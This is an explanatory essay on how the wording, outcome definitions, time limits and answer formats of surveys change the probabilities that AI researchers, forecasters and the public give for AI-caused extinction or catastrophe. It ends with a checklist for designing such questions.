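# How question wording and elicitation methods change stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

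## The questions, the surveys and what counts as a wording effect

Several research groups regularly ask AI scientists, forecasters and members of the public how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The answers depend partly on how the researchers ask. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events, asked several hundred college graduates for the chance that humanity will die out by 2100, from AI or any other cause. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median answer of 5%. The Institute then showed the same people the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". This time the median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described the result in an interview with Rodriguez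 and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

### What a stated probability is

A stated probability is the number a person gives when asked how likely something is. It may not match any belief the person held beforehand. Some respondents have thought about AI risk for years and repeat a figure they have used before, while others make one up on the spot because the survey asks for one. Even a sincere number can be hard to interpret. Karger recalls a New York Times journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. By his paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist about this, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she answered "maybe like 15%". Karger and Rodriguez had just agreed that 6% was already a large number for extinction from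 all causes combined.

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean the whole procedure that produces such a number, including the wording, the answer format, any examples on the page, the order of the questions, the setting and the payment.

For many rare events, a stated probability can be checked against records. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance that a given person in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. Death statistics put the chance at roughly one in 50,000, so her guess was at least twenty times too low.

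Forecasts of extinction by AI can't be checked against past cases, because it has never happened, and a forecast for 2100 can't be scored for decades. Even then, humanity's survival would fit a forecast of 5% about as well as a forecast of 1 in 15 million. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists "slow accuracy feedback" as a basic difficulty of the field. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the Institute's 2022 tournament, acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict unprecedented events.

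Karger hopes to find which ways of asking give the most accurate answers about risks with known frequencies, such as lightning and bee stings, and then use them to ask about extinction. He acknowledges that it is hard to judge how well this would carry over to events without a known frequency. For now, when two ways of asking about extinction give very different numbers, there is no record to check them against to see which is closer to the truth.

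### Median and mean

Answers about AI catastrophe are lopsided. Many people give a small number, some give a very large one, and nobody can go below zero. The median and the mean therefore differ. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number.

Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16%. If the person who answered 64% changes their answer to 99%, the mean rises to 23% and the median stays at 5%.

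*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the median describes a typical respondent, while the mean is higher because answers such as 50% or 90% raise it in proportion to their size.

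In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Katja Grace, who leads it, acknowledges that many of the 0% and 1% answers might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. So a headline figure can stay the same while a large minority of respondents mean something quite different from what they typed. A reader who compares a mean from one survey with a median from another will also find a threefold gap that has nothing to do with the wording of either.

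### Who answers, and how

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey goes to people who have published at leading AI venues. In 2023, the team contacted around 20,000 authors from six such venues, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and paid respondents $50. About 15% of those contacted, 2,778 people, took part. Respondents answer alone in about 15 minutes, and each is randomly assigned one of three versions of the extinction question. All respondents are also asked how good or bad the long-run impact of advanced AI will be, with human extinction given as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

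**The persuasion tournament.** From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. Eighty were experts, 32 of them on AI. The rest were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. Participants first forecast privately, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at what other teams had said. At every stage they could revise their forecasts and had to explain them.

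The Institute had no practical way to pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it collected each person's own view without a reward. Separately, it asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, because it could score those predictions. Karger acknowledges that the experts were a convenience sample of people willing to give months to the project. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

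According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-range questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

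The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer new sets of questions at intervals. Surveying the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell a change of mind from a change in who replied.

**Polls of the public.** The Institute recruited its college graduates through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, and asked them questions close to those in the tournament. Polling companies use larger samples, selected or weighted to resemble a country's adult population. They often ask how worried people are and offer a short list of verbal answers, so many of their results contain no probabilities. Most respondents in such polls are not specialists and may be meeting the question for the first time.

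### Why two questions get different answers

Two surveys can report different numbers because the questions were about different events, different people answered, or the wording itself changed the answers. Only the last is a wording effect, also called a framing effect. A difference can have more than one of these causes.

The most innocent reason for two probabilities to differ is that the questions ask about different events. The tournament had one question about the extinction of humanity by 2100 and another about a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave 6% for extinction and 20% for catastrophe. Far more events count as a catastrophe than as extinction, so anyone reasoning properly should give catastrophe the higher probability.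 Surveys can also differ in the events they cover. The three AI Impacts questions cover extinction together with severe and permanent disempowerment, whereas the tournament's extinction question leaves disempowerment out. That alone could explain a difference between their results.

The tournament's question on extinction caused by AI by 2100 shows how answers differ between groups of respondents. The AI experts gave a median of 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%. Both groups worked from the same long definition and had months to discuss it, so the eightfold gap must come from what the respondents know, what they are inclined to believe, and how they came to be in the group. Selection is a standing worry about the researcher survey too, since people who fear AI may be more willing to reply. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the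 subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. That is reassuring about the median, but less so about the mean, which a fairly small number of very worried people can shift.

A survey can isolate a wording effect by asking comparable respondents about the same event in different ways. AI Impacts has found such an effect in every round it has published, though for the arrival date of high-level machine intelligence rather than for catastrophe. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of respondents got three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half got three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. In the 2023 results, the fixed-date group put the 50% point 34 years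 away, and the fixed-probability group put it 17 years away. Because respondents were assigned at random, the two groups differ only by chance. The gap ran in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

It can be hard to tell whether two questions describe the same event. The same survey asked one group when machines will be able to do every *task* and another when they will be able to do every *occupation*. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the answers should be close, but the 50% point was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues say this seems to be a framing effect insofar as the two questions describe one event, but they also list reasons for doubt. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question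 came after several others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through these examples may have changed people's expectations. Respondents may also have pictured physical work in only one of the cases, or taken the automation of occupations to mean that employers actually adopt the machines. Only some of these explanations would make the gap a wording effect, and the data are not enough to tell which ones apply.

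The result for the graduates who moved from 5% to 1 in 15 million has a milder version of this problem. The event and the people stayed the same, so the way of asking caused the change. But the researchers changed the examples on the page and the form of the answer at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Grace and colleagues conclude from such results that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question greatly change the replies, even the combined answer of thousands of people to any one version is a poor guide to the truth. However, the survey's own questions about extinction and extremely bad outcomes got fairly steady answers in 2023, with medians of 5% on three wordings and 10% on the fourth. AI Impacts treats this as a sign that the researchers' concern is robust, and it is some evidence of that. But all four wordings asked for an ordinary probability, not odds,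 so their agreement doesn't show how the same researchers would have answered in the form "1 in X".

### The steps in asking

Anyone who writes or interprets a question about the probability of AI catastrophe has to consider five choices. The first is the outcome. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" for everything from annoyance to extinction. The second is the time horizon. The tournament asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100, while two of the three AI Impacts versions give no date. The third is the response format, which can be a percentage, odds, a set of ranges or a choice of words. The fourth is the context, meaning the example values and background that respondents see beforehand and the order of the questions. The fifth is whether to ask about the whole risk at once or about its parts, such as individual causes.

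Once the questions are drafted, researchers test them. AI Impacts asks trial respondents to say aloud what they think each question means, and gives different versions to random groups in the survey itself. Researchers can then check whether each person's answers are consistent. For example, nobody should rate extinction within 100 years as more likely than extinction at any time. Asking the same people again some months later, or after they have debated the question, gives an idea of how firmly they hold their estimates. Finally, researchers combine a few thousand answers, many of them round numbers and some of them guesses, into one figure.

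## Defining the outcome as extinction, disempowerment or mass death

In the general wording of its survey, AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment would leave people alive but permanently without control over their future. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave the general wording to about half of the people they asked about extinction. A quarter got a loss-of-control wording, in which "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" replaces "future AI advances". The last quarter got the general wording with a 100-year limit.

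In the table, the first figure in each cell is the median and the second is the mean.

| Cause named in the question | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5%, 15.7% (149 people) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) | 10%, 18.3% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) | in the pooled figure |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) | in the pooled figure |
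| All wordings pooled, mean only | 18.2% (311) | 16.6% (2,637) | 18.2% (1,489) |

The pooled means for 2022 and 2023 are weighted averages of the rows above them. The 2024 answers date from December of that year, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures in the last column come from an account of the results by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. Between 2023 and 2024 the median for the general wording doubled while the mean rose by only two percentage points, which can happen when many people answer either 5% or 10%. The samples also differed a little, as about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, compared with 15% the year before.

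The pooled row shows the same mean for 2022 and 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. In 2022, more than half of the respondents had the loss-of-control wording, which draws higher answers, and nobody had the 100-year limit. On the general wording alone, the mean has risen slightly in each round since 2022.

### Why the loss-of-control answers are odd

Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause extinction. A terrorist group could also use an AI system it controls to design a pathogen, or a government could use one to fight a war that kills everyone. The general wording covers all of these, so the probability of extinction from loss of control can't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances as a whole. Yet in 2023, the people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as the people asked about AI advances, and a mean 3.2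 percentage points higher.

Each respondent answered only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. Chance differences between the randomly assigned groups are also an unlikely explanation. The standard error of the difference between the two means is about 1.2 points, so a gap of 3.2 would be unusual if the wording made no difference. The 2022 gap was wider, at 4.8 points, but each group had only about 150 people and the standard error was 2.7, so that round alone is weak evidence of a wording effect.

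The effect of the wording is probably larger than 3.2 points, since a consistent group of people would give loss of control a *lower* figure than AI advances in general. If they attributed a third of the risk to terrorists, wars and other routes, an overall mean of 16.2% would imply about 11% for loss of control, and the actual figure was more than 8 points higher. We don't know how much of the risk the researchers assign to other routes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an attempt to put the general wording to 241 language models from 33 developers. Almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause, with malicious use, organisational failures and the pressures of an AI race as other candidates. The answers are some evidence of what is in the text that such models learn from, but only weak evidence of what AI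 researchers believe.

Several things could have raised the loss-of-control answers. One is that the phrase names a vivid cause. Respondents who read about humans failing to control advanced AI are given a route to extinction, while those who read about "future AI advances" have to think of routes themselves and may think of only one or two.

The phrase "human inability to control" can also sound like a settled fact, with only its consequences left open. Someone might believe that there is a 40% chance of humans losing control of advanced AI, and a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment if they do. Their answer should be 10%, which is 40% of 25%. If they take the loss of control as given, the same beliefs will lead them to answer 25%.

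Alternatively, the two wordings may make people picture different AI systems. "AI advances" could include a slightly better chatbot released next year, whereas "future advanced AI systems" suggests that very capable systems already exist. The outcome itself may add to the effect. Humans who are unable to control advanced AI are already partly disempowered, so respondents may feel that this inability nearly implies severe disempowerment.

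The survey data can't separate these explanations, because Grace and colleagues varied the wording to find out how much different scenarios worried people, not why a phrase raises the answer. Asking for the chance "that humans lose control of advanced AI, and that extinction follows" would help. If the answers fell below those to the general wording, the presupposition was probably raising the estimates. If they stayed high, vividness would be the more likely explanation.

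### Extinction and mass death

How the outcome is defined can affect stated probabilities far more than how the cause is phrased. In the persuasion tournament, the AI experts' median probability by 2100 was 12% for an AI catastrophe, defined by the death of a tenth of humanity, and 3% for extinction, defined by the death of nearly everyone. The superforecasters' medians were about 2% and 0.4%. The experts' figure for extinction was therefore a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was about a fifth. The experts' median was about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. Comparing forecasts of different outcomes can therefore distort the results almost as much as asking different groups of people.

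Other researchers count harms short of extinction as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants rate risks anonymously, read each other's reasoning and then revise their ratings. The experts rated the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-step scale, with written descriptions of the physical, financial and other harms at each step. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy was enough to reach the top step, "catastrophic". The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of reaching that step by 2030.

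A catastrophe as the tournament defined it would kill about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's definition includes events that kill nobody if the financial losses are large enough. Both definitions are sensible for their purposes. The Delphi definition suits a regulator or an insurer, who would care a great deal about a $100 billion loss, but its percentages can't be compared with estimates of extinction.

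Journalists do present estimates of these different outcomes side by side. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's view that there is a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. It then says that not all estimates are that alarming and reports the Delphi study's 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The percentages are the same, but killing all humans would mean about 8,000 times as many deaths as the study's threshold of a million. The article does state the full threshold, a million deaths or $100 billion, so an attentive reader can work this out. It also reports 18 separate risks, each above 10%, as one risk of 10%. IDM puts the tournament's estimate of extinction "near 3 per cent" without mentioning that this was the experts' figure and that the superforecasters' was far lower.

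The Forecasting Research Institute has kept its own definition of catastrophe. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek, the Institute asked in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. Repeating a definition word for word makes a forecast from 2026 comparable with one from 2022.

The definition of the AI matters as well as the definition of the harm. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed machine learning researchers in late 2019 and asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence would be. The median respondent gave 2% to the worst outcome, compared with 5% on AI Impacts' nearly identical question in 2023. One difference is that Zhang's team asked about machines that could do "every or almost every task" humans can do now, whereas AI Impacts asks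 about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second kind is more capable and might reasonably seem more dangerous. But the two surveys also reached different people in different years, and ChatGPT came out in between, so we can't tell how much the definition contributed to the gap.

### One probability for two outcomes

AI Impacts has a good reason to combine extinction and disempowerment in one outcome. To someone who cares about humanity's long-term future, permanent subjugation could be about as bad as extinction, and a question that left it out would miss much of what people fear. The tournament's extinction question does leave it out, so a future in which humans live on in comfort while machines make every important decision counts as survival. A forecaster who gives that future a 19% chance and extinction a 1% chance could honestly answer 1% in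 the tournament and 20% in the researcher survey.

An answer to a question that combines outcomes can't be split into a probability for each. If a researcher gives 5% to "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", their probability of extinction could be 5% or close to zero. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might also have had less severe outcomes in mind when answering the survey's question on long-run impact, whose worst option gives human extinction as an example. Because the answers were close to those on the questions about extinction or disempowerment, they suggest that most people meant one of those two outcomes. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment, because none of their questions is about extinction alone.

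*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more carefully distinguishes three endpoints. Extinction is the death of all living humans. Irreversible civilisational collapse is the permanent loss of enough capacity to rebuild, and disempowerment is the permanent loss of meaningful influence and of the mechanisms that could restore it. Under this definition of extinction, humanity is not extinct if a small group survives, whereas the tournament treats humanity as extinct once all but a few thousand people have died. The paper also points out that disempowerment could happen gradually, without beginning in a disaster that kills many people.

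AI Impacts' wording doesn't make clear whether a collapse of civilization counts. Suppose a respondent imagines ten million people farming by hand among the ruins, with no AI systems left to rule them. Nobody has disempowered these people in the usual sense, but humanity has lost most of its future. Some respondents will count this as "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment and others won't, so they will give different probabilities even if they agree about what is going to happen.

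Some people may not think disempowerment is bad. A reader who commented on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that apparently conflicting answers would be consistent if some people believe that severe disempowerment is good. The reader withdrew the point after realising that they had misread which questions the post was comparing, but it still applies to the compound outcome. Someone who would welcome rule by wise machines could give a high probability to "extinction or disempowerment" without being worried.

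Asking a separate question for each endpoint would solve most of this, though it would make the survey longer. Avoiding an existential disaster means avoiding all three endpoints, but researchers can't generally calculate the chance of that by multiplying the chances of avoiding each, because the endpoints aren't independent. For example, a war that doesn't kill everyone may still cause a permanent collapse. It is simpler to also ask for the probability that at least one endpoint occurs, and to check that it is at least as large as the largest of the three separate answers.

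News reports tend to leave out the second half of the compound outcome, disempowerment. When Grace and colleagues published the 2023 results in January 2024, the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's preprint also shortens the outcome to extinction. One section is headed "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and the caption of the main results table calls the figures estimates of "the probability that AI causes human extinction", although the same table prints the full question. Portfolio was more careful with the 2024 results and told its readers that the question was broader than extinction.

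The effect of a small addition to a compound question is also hard to isolate afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. The organisers adapted the general wording by inserting "unimpeded" in brackets, and replaced the free numerical answer with a set of ranges. Before the event, the median answer was 40–60% and the mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The paper names the changed question as one likely reason, since "unimpeded" prompts people to imagine AI development that nobody tries to slow or steer. It also names the answer ranges, the gap of more than two years between the surveys, and the self-selected audience. Self-selection probably had the largest effect, but the data can't confirm this because all four factors changed at once.

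### Every task or every occupation

In the researcher surveys, definitions have the largest effect on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In every round, respondents have expected machines to master every task decades before they master every occupation, although occupations are made up of tasks. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives each milestone a 50% chance of having been reached.

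| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some of the explanations that Grace and colleagues offer look weaker than others. One is that respondents considered adoption only when asked about occupations. Both definitions tell respondents, in italics, to think about feasibility and not adoption, so they would have had to overlook the instruction in one version and follow it in the other. Another is that respondents pictured physical work only for occupations, which fits poorly with another of their answers. Before the main question, they had to name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with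 77. Construction and other manual trades were not among the top five. If robots' clumsiness were the main reason for the late date, respondents would probably have named manual trades more often, although AI researchers may overestimate how hard their own jobs are to automate.

Question order seems a more promising explanation. People asked about occupations had just thought through particular jobs and looked for the hardest case they could find. People asked about tasks had not done this, and may not have noticed that "every task" includes the hardest parts of a surgeon's job. Grace and colleagues' peer-reviewed version from 2025 retains only question order and the assumption of undisrupted science, which accompanied only the tasks question, along with the possibility that people see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they are.

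A comparison with Zhang's survey suggests that respondents don't read the definitions very closely. Zhang's team asked about "every or almost every" task, which is a lower bar than every task and should have brought the date forward, but the 50% point was 2060, practically the same as the 2061 that AI Impacts got in 2016. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by decades, though it should have mattered little.

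The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the 2023 survey full of contradictions and finds it hard to believe that anyone could expect generations to pass between the two milestones. His doubts could lead one to treat the later date as meaningless, and there is also a technical argument for doing so. For the half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, 2116 is more than 40 years after the last date they were usually asked about, and comes from a curve that the researchers fitted to their three answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that such curves depend on judgement calls in both the fitting and the averaging. Grace and colleagues also tried a third method, which extrapolates from respondents' estimates of how far their own area of AI has come towards human level. It gave a median of 19 years, compared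 with 24 years when respondents were asked about tasks and 93 when they were asked about occupations.

It is still too strong to call the answers about occupations meaningless, because they respond to news about AI. The date for occupations came 48 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and a statistical test on part of the sample showed that this was very unlikely to be chance. The date for tasks moved in the same direction. The later date for occupations is odd, but that doesn't make the earlier date for tasks right. Thinking about surgeons and truck drivers may have corrected a hasty optimism about machines, which would make the answers about occupations the more considered ones. AI Impacts has published both dates since 2016 without choosing between them, which seems wise.

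Someone who believes that AI becomes really dangerous once it outperforms people at everything will expect that danger well before 2100 if they have the tasks date in mind, but after 2100 if they have the occupations date from 2023 in mind. In the second case, a question about extinction "by 2100" would leave out most of the danger they expect.

### The charge of alarmism

Scientific American's article reported the criticism that the survey's framing promotes alarm. Asking for the probability of human extinction can make a speculative idea look like a standard subject of scientific assessment, and almost any answer will be frightening. Even a 1% given only because the question asked for a number is a huge risk when everyone alive could die. Katja Grace says in the article that people are interested in what AI researchers think about these matters, and that researchers have an important role.

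That justifies asking, but it doesn't show that the questions are neutral. The survey's results are a better defence. The question on long-run impact offers good outcomes as well as bad ones, and in 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, so the format clearly left them free to be optimistic. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. When respondents in 2024 rated how much concern various scenarios deserved, 83% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information and only 43% for an AI-caused catastrophe. AI Impacts also tested one possible source of slant in a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. The question's examples of such research included work on long-term existential risk, and a random group also saw work on biased and unfair systems. The added example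 made no significant difference to the answers.

The critics' best evidence comes from outside the survey. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. Portfolio correctly points out that this doesn't refute AI Impacts' figures, since someone can believe in a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about disinformation in their daily work. An open question measures what people think of first, rather than how likely they find a risk once someone raises it. The criticism is most convincing when it is about the word "extinction" in headlines and captions, because "5% chance of extinction" is a more alarming and more precise claim than any respondent made.

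### A checklist for defining the outcome

- Give the number or share of people who must die, and the period within which they must die. "All but 5,000 people" and "10% of humanity within five years" are definitions, and "catastrophe" is not.
- Ask about extinction and disempowerment separately. If there is room for only one question, decide which of them the survey is for.
- Describe disempowerment by something that an observer could check, such as whether people could still shut down the systems that govern them if they wanted to.
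- Decide whether a ruined but free humanity counts, and say so in the question.
- Keep financial losses out of a question about deaths.
- State which causes count. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus, some respondents will blame the AI and others the terrorist.
- Look for phrases that take part of the event for granted, such as "human inability to control". To learn what people expect after a loss of control, ask first how likely they think the loss is.
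- Define the AI with as much care as the harm, because a machine that matches people at most things and a machine that surpasses them at everything may not seem equally dangerous.
- For comparisons with an earlier survey, copy its question exactly, including the parts that seem clumsy.
- Write the table captions and the press release with the full outcome in them. If the outcome is too long for a headline, assume that journalists will shorten it, and choose the short version yourself.

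## Setting the time horizon

Questions about AI catastrophe usually name a period, such as "by 2100" or "within the next 100 years". If humanity dies out by 2050, it has also died out by 2100, so the probability for a longer period can't be lower than for a shorter period within it. Someone who gives 6% by 2050 and 4% by 2100 has made a mistake.

How much more risk the longer period should carry depends on how the risk is spread over time. The simplest assumption is that it is the same every year. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r* and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so the risk over the whole period is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

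If the risk is constant over time, a 5% risk over a century comes to about 0.05% a year, or 0.5% a decade. Dividing by the number of years is accurate enough for risks this small, but not for larger ones. At 10% a decade, the chance of surviving ten decades is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the risk over the century is about 65%. Adding up the ten decades would give 100%, which is too high because each decade's 10% risk applies only if humanity has survived the decades before it.

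A constant risk makes sense for asteroids, which are about as likely to hit the Earth in 2030 as in 2090, but it makes less sense for AI. Many people who worry about AI think that today's systems couldn't kill everyone, that much more capable ones might, and that the danger will shrink again if people learn to control them. A forecaster who expects the more capable systems in the 2040s, and sees a 5% chance that their arrival leads to extinction within a few years, could consistently answer 5% for extinction by 2060, by 2100 and by 3000.

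Low answers to questions with no time limit, such as the general question in AI Impacts' survey, are hard to reconcile with a constant annual risk. Even a 0.05% annual risk adds up to about 39% over a thousand years and 99% over ten thousand. A researcher who gives 5% to extinction at any time in the future either expects the risk to eventually fall towards zero or wasn't thinking about the distant future.

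### Answers that ignore the period

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to give nearly the same answer when the scale of a question changes greatly. In the best-known example, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 migrating birds as to save 200,000. In a forecast, scope includes the length of the period.

The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters while competing in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In early 2012, when Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria looked as if it might fall, they tested scope insensitivity by asking one random group of forecasters how likely it was to fall within three months and another how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

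At a constant monthly risk, a 15% chance over three months becomes 28% over six, so the superforecasters adjusted for the period almost as much as they should have. The ordinary forecasters' 40% would have become 64%. Nobody saw both versions, so the superforecasters must have considered the period without a comparison to prompt them. Their lower estimates were also more accurate, since Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Syria was an unusually extreme case, and on other questions ordinary forecasters did adjust for the period, though not enough.

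The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that people would ignore the period. He thought they would replace a hard question (how likely is this within three months?) with an easier one (how strong are the arguments that it will happen?). People seem likely to make the same substitution with AI risk, because questions such as whether a machine's goals would conflict with ours, or whether people could switch it off, have no date attached. Someone who weighs the arguments on these questions could easily arrive at one probability and give it for any period.

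AI researchers may be prone to this. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI and, as far as anyone knows, have no unusual skill at forecasting. It is also uncertain whether the care superforecasters take with three- and six-month horizons carries over to 2050 and 2100.

### The 100-year limit in the researcher survey

In the 2023 researcher survey, adding "within the next 100 years" to the general wording left the median at 5% and lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%.

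The difference in means is 1.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.1, so it could easily be chance. The data are consistent with the time limit having no effect or lowering the mean by almost four points. The medians are even less informative, because so many people answer exactly 5% that the median can stay there while opinions on either side of it change.

Respondents may have ignored the 100-year limit and given their general opinion of how dangerous AI is, whichever version of the question they saw. Or they may have considered the limit and concluded that nearly all of the danger falls within the next 100 years. If we take the two means at face value, about nine-tenths of it does.

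The effect of the time limit may depend on which of the survey's two dates for machines outperforming people respondents had in mind. Those thinking of the 2047 date for every task had little reason to lower their answers, because the limit does not end until 2123. The limit should have lowered answers a lot among those thinking of the 2116 date for every occupation.

Another possibility is that people who saw no time limit assumed one. When asked what "future AI advances" will do to humanity, most people probably picture their own lifetime and their children's. Adding "within the next 100 years" would then only make that assumption explicit.

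AI researchers distinguish between time periods when they see two of them together. About 300 respondents estimated the chance of explosive technological progress after machines outperform people at everything. Their median was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within 30 years. The median chances that AI would be vastly better than humans were 10% and 60% for the same periods. However, each person asked about extinction saw only one version of the question, and the Syrian experiment suggests that people are most likely to overlook the period when they see only one.

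The 100-year limit was too long to settle whether respondents were insensitive to scope, since even a careful respondent could have good reasons to ignore it. A ten-year limit would be a better test. The combined forecast gave machines only a 10% chance of mastering every task by 2027, so a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment within ten years would be hard to explain any other way.

### Asking for several dates

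The table shows the persuasion tournament's median forecasts for its three dates, as Hadshar reports them in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute. The figures in brackets are what the forecast for 2100 would imply for each earlier date if the risk were the same every year.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% (0.04%) | 0.03% (0.14%) | 0.38% |
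| Extinction by AI, AI experts | 0.02% (0.31%) | 1.1% (1.1%) | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% (0.22%) | 0.73% (0.77%) | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% (1.3%) | 5% (4.5%) | 12% |

Both groups' forecasts varied with the period. They thought disaster by 2030 was far less likely than it would be if the risk were constant over time, which makes sense if dangerous systems don't exist yet. Expert forecasts for 2050 had caught up with the constant-risk figures, so the experts saw above-average danger in the 2030s and 2040s. The superforecasters placed more than 90% of their extinction risk after 2050. Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the overall pattern may not match any single participant's view.

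The choice of date also changes how far apart the two groups appear. The experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. In percentage points, however, the gap grew from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. A journalist could therefore make the disagreement look extreme by quoting the 2030 ratio.

After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour, would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction was 1% by 2100, compared with 0.225% for the same people without it, and 3% by 2200. The 23 AI experts who answered gave 6% for 2100 and 7% for 2200, so adding a century tripled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts'. The question, as Hadshar quotes it, covered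 human extinction without naming AI as the cause, so some of the added risk may come from wars or diseases unrelated to AI.

**Polls of the public.** In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and weighted the answers to represent the country. It estimated that 9% of adults thought this at least "moderately likely" within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. The arithmetic of constant risk doesn't apply to these figures because they are shares of people, but they show that the public also adjusts for the period when a survey asks about more than one. Asking about both periods hints that the answers should differ, so the poll doesn't show how people would respond if asked about only one.

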